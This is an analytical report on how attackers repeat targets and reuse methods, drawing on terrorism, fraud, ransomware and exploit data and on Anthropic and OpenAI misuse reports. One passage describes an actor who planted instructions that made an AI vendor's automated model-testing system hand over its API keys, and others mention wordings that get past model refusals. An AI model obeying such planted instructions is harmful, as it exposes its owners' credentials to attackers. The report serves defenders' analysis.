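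The smaller groups in a region had the longest periods of raised risk, up to 14 weeks for ISIS in Yemen. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small groups have to attack more often to stay visible. They had to drop the 46% of attacks in the database that had no known or suspected perpetrator.

This doesn't prove event dependence. A circle with a radius of 20 kilometers can hold a whole city, so the second attack may have hit a different target. The formula also assumes a steady rate of attacks across each window, but the rate varies. *Detecting trends and shocks in terrorist activities* describes calm periods followed by massive waves, and lists new leaders, military interventions and domestic politics among the causes. The random gaps beyond 100 kilometers are evidence against a wave across the whole organization, but a local offensive lasting two months would look the same as a boost. The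 cause may not matter much to a commander placing patrols for the next month, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to rebuild a checkpoint.

### The World Trade Center, 1993 and 2001

On February 26, 1993, a truck bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center's North Tower killed six people and injured more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who led the plot, had hoped to topple one tower into the other. Eight and a half years later, hijackers flew airliners into both towers. The main planner of that attack was Yousef's uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had sent money to one of the 1993 plotters.

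The gap of eight and a half years was longer than any window Chuang and colleagues measured. Risk heterogeneity is a better explanation, since the towers were as tall, famous and closely tied to American finance in 2001 as in 1993. The family connection also suggests that some of the people involved saw the first attempt as unfinished.

After the 1993 bombing, the World Trade Center's owner tightened control over vehicles and visitors, improved the stairwell lighting and held evacuation drills. The tighter control made another truck bomb harder but did nothing against aircraft. The evacuation took more than four hours in 1993, while in 2001 most people who were able to leave got out in under an hour. The record of attacks was a good guide to the target but not to the method, and the improvements that helped most were those that didn't depend on how the buildings were attacked.

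The World Trade Center was attacked in 1993 and again in 2001, but like other famous cases, it is a poor guide to how often attackers return to a target. Between the two attacks, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa and a US Navy destroyer in Yemen, and in 2001 the hijackers also hit the Pentagon. A list of past targets would have included the towers but none of these other sites.

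### People who pay scammers more than once

Victims of fraud often don't report it, so researchers have turned to scammers' own records. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) merged four databases covering 20 years and 1.33 million Americans who had sent money in response to mail scams, such as fake lottery prizes and psychic readings. *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact* (2025), by Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, also draws on the records of four scam operations, and reports that 62% of victims responded to more than one mailing. A chronic group of 8.8% responded more than 20 times and lost an average of $1,771 each.

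Langton and colleagues found that a small percentage of victims accounted for most of the losses. Spread over at least 21 responses, $1,771 averages no more than about $84 per payment, an amount a bank would have little reason to question. This supports their case for intervening early, because the harm builds up through payments that look harmless individually.

The 62% can't be turned into a relative risk because the databases include only people who paid at least once, so they don't show how often the scammers' letters failed with everyone else. They do show some lasting differences between victims. People in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than people in their 50s, and those under 30 were 24% less likely. These differences are small compared with the gap between someone who pays once and someone who pays 20 times.

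Event dependence is easier to see in fraud than in burglary because scammers keep records of their victims. *Love as Bait*, a review of research on romance scams, reports that when a victim stops paying, some scammers admit the deception but claim to have truly fallen in love, while others pose as a third party who can recover the lost money for a fee. Scammers also pass victims' names to other scammers on "sucker lists". Someone on such a list faces a higher risk because they paid before, even if they have since become more careful. Police who seize a list can use it to decide whom to warn first.

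### Organizations hit by ransomware twice

Estimates of the share of ransomware victims that are attacked again range from about 2% to 78%. Most of this spread comes from differences between sources, with security companies' surveys giving the high figures. ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times* reports a Barracuda Networks survey in which 31% of victims had suffered more than one attack. Claims Journal (2024) covers a Cybereason survey in which 78% of organizations that paid a ransom were hit again, 36% by the same attacker and 42% by a different one.

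These surveys seem to draw on an unusual group of organizations. In Barracuda's, 57% had suffered a successful ransomware attack within a year. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, only 1% of businesses reported a ransomware attack, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Differences in company size and country may explain part of the gap, but a reference class made up mostly of victims is a poor basis for a general rate.

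The British survey has too few ransomware victims to be of much use for counting second attacks. It does show that victims of cybercrime as a whole, which is mostly phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), are often hit repeatedly. The median victim suffered three crimes in the year and the mean was 19, so a small number of businesses must have suffered a great many.

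Ransomware groups also publish their own records. Most run leak sites, where they name victims and threaten to release stolen data. Researchers at the security company Orange Cyberdefense searched for names that appeared more than once. SC Media reports that they found about 200 repeats among 11,000 victims, or 1.8%. (In The Hacker News' *Between crossovers* (2024), an article by the same team, the count is "over 100".)

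Orange's figure of 1.8% for repeat victims is probably too low, because leak sites omit most victims. The shutdown of Hive revealed five to six times as many victims as the group's site had listed. Suppose each attack independently has a one-in-six chance of being listed, and 216 of 1,800 victims (12%) are attacked twice. Six of those 216 would appear twice and 60 once, along with 264 of the 1,584 victims attacked once. Six repeats among 330 listed names is 1.8%, so a true rate of 12% could produce the figure Orange found.

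The 12% is probably too high. Groups mostly list victims who refuse to pay, and a company that refuses once will probably refuse again, so the two listings aren't independent. Many repeat listings also don't reflect a second attack. Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026) examined 49 organizations that two groups had each claimed in the first half of 2026, with a median of 12 days between claims. Some duplicates come from a single break-in, either because two allied groups both advertise it or because an unpaid partner takes the stolen data to another group. Others are made up. One group, 0APT, invented 549 victims. Without them, the number of claimed victims in early 2026 fell 6% instead of rising 15%.

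Genuine second attacks can follow very quickly. The FBI's *Two or More Ransomware Variants Impacting the Same Victims* (2023) describes attacks with two kinds of ransomware on the same company within ten days, most of them within 48 hours. Few companies can repair their systems in two days, so whatever let the first attacker in was probably still open. When the second attack comes months later, Bitdefender blames companies for fixing only the flaw the first attackers used. These later attacks are an example of risk heterogeneity, and preventing them requires repairing more than that one flaw.

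*Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) also found lasting differences between kinds of target. American organizations made up 44% of victims with a known nationality, although the United States produces 26% of world economic output. Industrial companies were overrepresented too. Müller and Yannikos caution that this may reflect weak security as much as the attackers' preferences.

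### What counts as a target in AI misuse

The target of AI misuse can be the victim, the AI service, the model or a stolen key, and the evidence applies differently to each.

If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to a retiree, the retiree is a target in the ordinary sense, and the findings from scammers' records should apply almost unchanged. But the AI company sees drafts of letters and often doesn't know who receives them. Banks are better placed to notice a repeat victim. When the company can identify the victim, such as when a hacker's requests name a hospital, the FBI's 48-hour figure is a good reason to send the warning the same day.

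An AI service is a target when people open fake accounts on it or try to get around its safeguards. This happens all the time at a large service, so knowing that it was attacked last week barely helps its defenders predict attacks this week. Attacks on a narrower target, such as a new feature or one sign-up page, may follow a useful pattern. Farrell and Pease use "near repeat" for attacks on similar targets as well as neighboring ones, and in that sense an attack on one AI company suggests that its competitors may be attacked too. One actor, discussed later, attacked thirty AI companies.

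A model has the same weaknesses for everyone who uses it. If a certain wording gets past its refusals, it will keep working until the developer changes the model or adds a filter, which protects everyone at once. This is close to pure risk heterogeneity, but there is also some event dependence, because people who succeed tell others how they did it.

Stolen API keys are closer to event dependence, because the theft creates the risk and canceling the key ends it. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Bitdefender describes brokers who sell one set of stolen passwords to several ransomware groups, each of which then attacks separately, and a thief could sell an API key in the same way. But the risk returns if the owner left the key in a public code repository and does the same with its replacement, so the company should also find out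 how the key leaked.

The time windows transfer least well to AI misuse. Al-Qaeda's four-week window reflects how long it takes to prepare a bombing, whereas a thief can use a stolen key within minutes. Before deciding how long to watch a target after an attack, an AI company would have to measure the time between attacks in its own records, using a comparison like the one Chuang and colleagues made.

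## Methods that attackers reuse

Attackers reuse methods because repeating one that works is easy, while a new one takes effort to develop and may fail. The best data on this come from computer security, where antivirus programs record which flaw each attack tried to use. Security researchers call such a flaw a vulnerability and the code that takes advantage of it an exploit.

### The work-averse attacker

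Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that an attacker avoids unnecessary work, whereas many security standards assume that attackers will eventually use every serious flaw they can reach. Their model covers mass attackers, who target large numbers of ordinary computers, but not specialists who prepare for months to enter one valuable network.

The attacker begins with an exploit that works on a fraction θ of N computers. Owners gradually install the fix (they "patch" the flaw) at a rate λ, so the number of computers still open after time t is

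Nθe^(−λt)

Keeping the old exploit running costs almost nothing. The attacker mainly has to disguise the code from antivirus programs, and software can do that in minutes. A new exploit has a large fixed cost, C. If each computer brings in revenue r, the attacker needs C/r computers to recover that cost. Let G be the number of computers that the new exploit would add to those the old one reaches, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. The best time to switch is then

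T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × G]

provided the expression in square brackets is at least 1. A more expensive exploit lengthens the wait. More revenue per computer, or more newly reachable computers, shortens it.

Suppose a new exploit costs $20,000 and each compromised computer is worth $1 to the attacker. An attacker who already controls 100,000 computers through a flaw in one version of a browser gains almost nothing from a second flaw in that version, because it opens the same machines. If a flaw in a different program adds 50,000 machines, the attacker gains $50,000 from a $20,000 exploit. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version and replace it slowly. It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit.

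Allodi and colleagues studied the reuse of exploits in records from the antivirus company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They paired earlier and later attacks on similar computers. In every type of software, the most common pair was two attacks on the same flaw. A later attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

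Internet Explorer 7 was an apparent exception to the rule, because attackers used two different flaws in that one version. But the code for one exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the other, so the extra exploit had taken almost no work. The case fits the model better than a result with no apparent exceptions would have.

The evidence is limited because the records end in 2013 and the regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks hit. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern, although Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many competing sellers offer exploits in underground markets. Antivirus programs also detect familiar attacks more easily than new ones, so their records probably overstate reuse.

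Still, some exploits last a very long time. In 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added five flaws dating from 2008–2010 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. One of the five was from the Internet Explorer pair.

Under the model, reuse should also stop if the cost of a new exploit falls to zero, because the attacker then has no reason to wait and behaves like the all-powerful attacker in the security standards. AI tools that find flaws and write exploits cheaply move the cost closer to zero. A reuse rate measured when exploits were expensive is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers will reuse them once they are cheap.

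### From known attacks to priorities

Network defenders can't fix everything at once, and attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier work in which web attacks concentrated on about 100 of 50,000 recorded vulnerabilities. A list of the flaws that attackers actually use is therefore valuable. CISA has kept such a list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, since 2021. According to CISA (2026), a flaw is added only if it has an official identification number, evidence of exploitation, and clear guidance on what to do about it.

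The catalog held about 1,800 flaws in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*. CISA added 17 in January 2026 and 39 in November. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions in the year to November 27, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025. As with the totals of banned accounts, the increase doesn't show how much attacks rose, because each addition is dated by when CISA listed the flaw, which for the Internet Explorer exploit was 16 years late.

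Until 2026, the catalog by itself set deadlines for US federal agencies. A June directive from CISA (2026) replaced this with a ranking based on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control?

CISA wants the fastest repairs for listed flaws that give an attacker total control of a public system. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. In the most serious cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair.

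Only the question about the catalog concerns prior attempts. An analyst could answer the other three for a flaw that nobody has used, so the directive combines a record of attacks with a simple form of threat modeling. An AI company could rank the known ways around its model's refusals the same way. It would give top priority to a wording that works on the public model, that misusers already share, that a script can submit thousands of times, and that defeats all the safeguards instead of one.

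A catalog of past attacks can't help defenders anticipate the first attack on a flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, is meant to help with this. It uses facts about each flaw, such as the product it affects, its age and whether exploit code is publicly available. A statistical model trained on past attacks compares these facts with those of flaws that attackers did and didn't use. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes the output as the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. In effect, the system uses the record of similar flaws to estimate a base rate for a flaw that has no history of attacks.

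Defenders judge such forecasts by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a rule would have selected for fixing. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that are attacked. For example, a hypothetical organization has 10,000 open flaws, and attackers will try to use 200 of them next month.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Attacked flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
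| Fix every flaw rated severe | 5,000 | 160 | 80% | 3.2% |
| Fix every flaw with a forecast above 10% | 300 | 120 | 60% | 40% |

The forecast rule takes 6% of the work and catches three quarters as many attacked flaws. To catch the other 40, the organization would need 4,700 more repairs, or about 118 for each additional flaw caught. That could be worthwhile for a power station but not for a small shop. The forecast also depends on attackers' preferences staying roughly constant, because the model learns from flaws they chose in the past.

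### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from the year to autumn 2025. Leaving out employees' errors and misuse of their access, intruders got in through these known routes:

| Entry route | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software vulnerability | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Abusing stolen or weak passwords and other credentials | 13% |
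| Pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone) | 6% |

These four familiar routes account for two thirds of the breaches, but their order changed. Vulnerabilities overtook passwords and other credentials to rank first for the first time in the report's 19 years, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Part of the fall in credentials may come from a change in classification, since TechTarget reports that Verizon separated pretexting from credential misuse this year. But the rise in exploited vulnerabilities is too large to dismiss. A company that had divided its budget by the previous year's shares would have chosen sensible categories but spent too little on patching.

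Slow repairs help explain why old exploits keep working. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon blames this on the growing number of vulnerabilities, which makes it harder to decide what to patch first. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

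But defenders can rely less on a record of known flaws than they once could. Verizon reports more zero-days than a year earlier. These are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, so no patching schedule could have prevented those attacks. Verizon also says AI has cut the time from disclosure to attack from months to hours in some cases, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR*. At that speed, an attacker can act before a three-day deadline, and well before a 43-day median.

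Even when attackers exploit new flaws faster, the rest of the attack may be familiar. An intruder who enters through a new vulnerability may then steal files and demand a ransom in the usual way. Verizon found that where attackers used AI to develop malware, fewer than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with one known example or none. The median was 55 known examples. AI companies describe similarly familiar methods in their own misuse reports. Defenses against the later steps, such as limiting what one stolen account can reach, therefore still help when the entry point is new. Similarly, the better stairwell lighting at the World Trade Center helped people evacuate in 2001, even though the method of attack was new.

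### Terrorists and familiar weapons

Terrorist groups have even stronger reasons to avoid experiments. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and several types of bombs are reliable and cause enough fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says these weapons accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

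How rare new methods look depends on how finely an analyst categorizes them. *Predicting Novel Terrorism*, by Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, examined 42,252 attacks by 1,121 known groups between 2005 and 2016. It classed an attack as novel if its combination of weapon type, attack type, target type and country had not occurred since 1970, and 1,685 attacks (4%) qualified. The first car bomb at a police station in one country would count as novel even if such attacks were common in a neighboring country, which means far fewer than 4% of the attacks were inventions. The definition also leaves out improvements within a category, such as a much better bomb of an old type.

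Novel attacks killed 55% more people and wounded 78% more than other attacks of the same type, against the same type of target, in the same region and year. Familiar attacks were just as likely to succeed, by the database's definition of success. Before adjusting for these factors, novelty has almost no correlation with deaths, which suggests that many novel attacks happened in places or took forms that were otherwise less deadly. If 4% of attacks are novel and they kill 1 to 1.55 times as many people per attack as the rest, they account for roughly 4% to 6% of deaths.

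The study period leaves out September 11, 2001, which Lampe and colleagues use as an example of novelty because the hijackers combined familiar elements in a way that was new to the United States. Adding its roughly 3,000 deaths to the 150,000 or so in the data would raise the worldwide share of deaths from novel attacks by only about two percentage points. It would raise the share for the United States alone far more, as the Cato Institute's figures showed. The global average favors defenses against guns and bombs, but a country where familiar attacks are rare has more reason to worry about novel ones.

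Lampe and colleagues also looked for early warnings of novel attacks in 2.2 million newspaper articles about the groups. A computer program measured how much of the wording expressed emotions such as anger and sadness, or concerned subjects such as risk and power. The amount of coverage did not predict whether a group would attack again. Sadder wording, however, went with a longer wait until the next attack, about 37 days for each percentage point, and with a higher chance that the attack would be novel.

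Police could hardly use these results to decide when to expect a new kind of attack. Sad words made up only 0.22% of the text on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, so a typical difference between articles corresponds to about a week. In this part of the data, 84% of attacks are counted as preceding a novel attack by the same group, although only 4% of attacks were novel. The model therefore seems to predict whether a group will ever do something new, which most large groups eventually do, rather than whether its next attack will be new. The results are also correlations within one set of attacks, not forecasts checked against later ones.

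The history of the Islamic State shows how groups move from a familiar weapon to a better one. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, divides the adoption of a technology into four phases. In the first, experiments often fail. In the second, the group refines its methods while commercial products improve. This can lead to the third, a breakthrough and a sharp rise in effective use. In the fourth, security forces respond and each side adapts to the other. In the mid-2010s the Islamic State improved its vehicle bombs by trial and error, using scooters, tanks and bulldozers. It also used drones to drop bombs and spot for artillery. But late in the battle of Mosul in 2017, its vehicle bombs got worse because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Reusing a method therefore takes skilled people as well as designs, at least when the knowledge is hard to write down.

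The group's use of AI began with propaganda. Supporters started making AI images around 2023, and after the Crocus City Hall attack in Moscow in March 2024, one of them circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. This started an argument about whether Islam permitted such tools, and supporters blurred the presenter's face in later videos. In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan branch declared AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then retracted the statement. The magazine's practical advice was shallow, such as asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business.

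Attackers also appear to be using AI operationally, again with familiar weapons. CSIS describes an Indian charge sheet over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, which reportedly says the main accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, with cumulative effects. Broekaert and Clarke largely agree about likely uses, but think AI also makes the worst cases more severe.

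The clumsy advice of 2025 is only weak evidence that the group will stay clumsy. In Broekaert and Clarke's scheme, successful adoption usually begins with a phase of poor results. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, but its members went on to use sarin.

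## What AI companies' records of misuse show

AI companies can see what attackers ask for while they are still preparing, which police and antivirus firms rarely can. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish accounts of what they find. Most of the misuse they describe is familiar crime, espionage and propaganda, done faster and by fewer people. It is hard to tell from these accounts how common any of this misuse is, because they cover only people a company noticed, investigated and chose to write about.

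### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each user's actions and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. The catalog separates tactics, which are goals such as stealing data, from techniques, which are ways of reaching them. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, about 17 per account.

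| What the user sought help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

These percentages describe a selected group of offenders, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to map onto the catalog. Someone who spent weeks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have been much more likely to qualify than someone who asked one malicious question and left. Four in five of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, which may reflect this selection as much as attackers' preferences. The study also doesn't count Claude's other users, so the 67.3% can't be converted into a rate of malware writing among users in general.

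The 6.5% also includes only users who moved through a network with Claude's help before Anthropic banned them. If Anthropic bans a user who is still writing malware, it can't see any later break-in. The share of users who would eventually have asked Claude for help moving through a network could be much higher.

Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor. One case that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved a single propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. If the 832 accounts include clusters like that, there are fewer attackers than accounts, and the most persistent attackers are counted many times.

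Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Security analysts more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, which makes the risk zero if any of them is zero. With addition, an account that produced working malware still gets a substantial score even if investigators know of no victim. Addition therefore suits a team deciding which accounts to examine first. But the score is not a probability, and Guru and colleagues warn against reading it as a forecast of whether an attack will succeed.

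The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Newer models could also explain some of it, since a more capable model contributes more even when users ask for the same things.

A modest change in scores can also move many accounts across a fixed boundary. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumption, since the study doesn't give one), an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share above the boundary from 33% to 56%. The techniques changed only moderately. Searches for valid accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, phishing fell 8.6%, and the category that includes malware writing fell 12%. All of this fits a real move toward work inside victims' networks, but the 1.7-fold rise in the share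 is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the users became.

### Why counting techniques fails

When attackers use AI, investigators can no longer treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of skill and funding. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users in the sample employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. Whether users worked through a chat window, a programming tool or direct access through software made no measurable difference to risk.

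One reason is that the model supplies the techniques. Someone who asks for a program that steals passwords and avoids antivirus software may get several techniques in a single reply without knowing what any of them is called. The count then depends on what the model can produce as much as on what the user knows.

A count of techniques also doesn't show how they were combined. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about 16 techniques, one at a time, over a month, and a criminal writes software that makes an AI agent run the same 16 in sequence against a hundred companies overnight. Both would have the same list of techniques in the catalog.

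In a similar case from the sample, the maximum score of 100 went to a suspected state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out most stages of an intrusion with human input at only a few points, and the ATT&CK catalog has no entry for this kind of automation.

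The stage at which an attacker uses AI is somewhat more informative. The 54 accounts that sought help moving through a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This gap is small and may partly result from the scoring method, which gives more points for harm and for help from the model. Guru and colleagues also expect the gap to shrink as less skilled users take up the same techniques. For now, though, "accounts that act inside someone else's network" is a better reference class for defenders than "accounts that used many techniques", because the level of risk barely changes with the number of techniques.

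### Familiar techniques, new flaws

In its September 2026 case studies, Anthropic reports that none of the cyber operations depended on an "entirely novel technique". The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, phishing and other methods that defenders have known for years. Verizon's finding that AI-assisted attackers mostly use well-documented techniques probably isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data behind the 832-account study.

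Yet the same case studies describe previously undocumented software flaws. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates had AI agents search security products for weaknesses around the clock. They found several unknown flaws in one major product and, in a single month, more than a dozen possible ones in network equipment. A French-speaking activist working alone found an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and used it to take over at least four sites.

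The two findings are compatible because they describe attacks at different levels of detail. Breaking into a website through a software flaw is an old technique, but this flaw was new. Lampe and colleagues' study of terrorism had the same difficulty with level of detail. The relevant level depends on the defense. CISA's catalog of exploited flaws could not have protected the first WordPress victims, but an alert for new administrator accounts might have, because attackers often create one after breaking in.

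The bigger change was in how attackers organized the work. A Russian espionage operation had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14.

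Past records can therefore remain a fair guide to the types of attack while badly underestimating their number. A historical figure for how many organizations one person can attack in a month comes from a time when that person did most of the work by hand. The espionage group's search for new flaws also fits the work-averse attacker model, which predicts less reuse of exploits as new ones take less work to develop. Even with new exploits, though, the group still got into some networks by the easier route of weak or stolen passwords.

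Attacks in which the AI acts more autonomously don't necessarily do more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that people still usually chose the targets and decided how to profit. A defender who ranked cases only by how much the AI did on its own would rank some of the worst ones too low.

### One approach, thirty companies

The clearest example of a repeat attacker in these records is GTG-50020, Anthropic's name for a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. In one case, the actor took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

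The actor then turned to the AI industry. It planted instructions that caused one AI vendor's automated model-testing system to hand over its keys, including API keys for several AI providers, which the actor used to continue the attack at the victim's expense. After finding one approach that worked, the actor repeated it against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small adjustments for each. The stated aim was access to an unreleased Claude model. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

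From a record of this actor's past targets, defenders would have expected more attacks on hotels and payment companies. Once the actor had attacked its first AI vendor, the record became an excellent guide to the next thirty attacks, provided somebody shared it quickly. If the attacks were evenly spaced, there were seven or eight a day, so a warning sent 24 hours after the campaign began would have reached about 22 of the thirty companies in time. A warning sent after three days would have reached seven or eight.

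The case also shows that a base rate depends on what is counted. An analyst could record one attacker, one method or thirty attempted break-ins. The thirty attempts are the relevant count for a company estimating how often its own systems will face such an attack. But that count would badly overstate how many attackers know the method, because one attacker made all thirty attempts. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them succeeded, so the case provides no success rate.

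### Old schemes and returning actors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports more than 40 networks since February 2024, where a network is a group of accounts that OpenAI attributes to one operation. The threat actors mostly added AI to work they were already doing. Scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages and write advertisements, and a scam center in Myanmar also used it to assign desks and dormitory beds. In the hacking cases, OpenAI found no new tactics and no sign that its models had given attackers abilities they couldn't have found elsewhere.

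The later reports describe similar schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men and a set of fake law firms that offered to recover money lost in earlier scams, another example of target persistence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, whose posts attracted almost no attention. One of their tactics, which OpenAI calls apparently novel, was to pose as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage an influencer's criticism of the country. Fake identities are an old tool, so the novelty is again in the details.

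Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", appears as a target in both companies' records. OpenAI's February and June reports list him as a target of harassment, and Anthropic's September cases include a Chinese surveillance operation that monitored his account. These repeated cases are enough reason to expect further attempts against him, even without a statistical model.

Some actors also return. OpenAI first reported a Russian propaganda operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, it banned new accounts that were writing for the same fake news outlets. The operators requested far fewer images and more video scripts than before, and used other companies' tools to make the videos. A classifier trained on the 2024 images would have caught little of the new activity, although the outlets were still recognizable.

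Another actor moved to a competitor. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z, and the following year Anthropic exposed an operation that turned out to be run by the same actor. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. In OpenAI's own records, the actor would have appeared to stop after a ban. A recidivism rate based on one company's data is therefore too low, by an amount the company can't measure alone.

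Refusals can be misleading in the same way. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. A company that counted refusals as prevented attacks would have counted this one, and OpenAI learned otherwise only because the user came back. (The campaign achieved little. The most popular of its images that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.)

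These influence operations typically reach small audiences, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation behind a fake think tank in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed it in Category 5 on a six-category impact scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. Front organizations are a very old method, so a defender could have predicted the operation's form from past cases, but a forecast of its reach from the same cases would have been much too low.

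The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. An AI company may see only a small part of an important operation, and the amount of AI use it records is a poor measure of the harm.

### Why published cases can't give a base rate

Anthropic chooses its case studies for being notable and novel, and OpenAI describes some of its findings as a selection of what it disrupted. Such choices can greatly distort how common each kind of misuse appears. Suppose a company disrupts 950 routine operations and 50 unusual ones in a year, and publishes 10 of the routine ones and 20 of the unusual ones. Unusual operations would then make up two-thirds of the published cases, although they were only 5% of the operations disrupted.

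| | Operations disrupted | Cases published | Chance of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 10 | about 1% |
| Unusual | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Share that is unusual | 5% | 67% | |

A reader of the 30 published cases would conclude that most misuse is unusual. If the company also published the chances of publication in the last column, the reader could correct for this by dividing each number of cases by its chance. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI don't include those chances.

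Anthropic looked for novelty and found no entirely new technique in its cyber cases, which suggests that its routine cases contain even less novelty. This is a reasonable argument that attackers mostly reuse methods, but it rests on case studies of only six groups. Even if the six were a random sample, finding no new technique among them would be compatible with up to about 39% of all groups using one.

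Detection distorts the record in the opposite direction. Both companies use past investigations to improve their detection systems, so these systems, like antivirus programs, probably catch familiar misuse more easily than new methods. New methods are therefore probably less common among detected operations than among all attempts, even though they are overrepresented in the detected cases that the companies publish. The reports don't show which effect is larger.

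It is also unclear what should count as an attempt. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, including work on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The users were working scientists who hid their location or the purpose of their research, and Anthropic explicitly doesn't claim that they intended harm. Counting these cases as five attempts to build a weapon would be wrong, but leaving them out would ignore that the same knowledge could help someone who did intend harm. OpenAI has a similar problem with everyday requests, such as translating a text or fixing code, that are harmless or criminal depending on who is asking.

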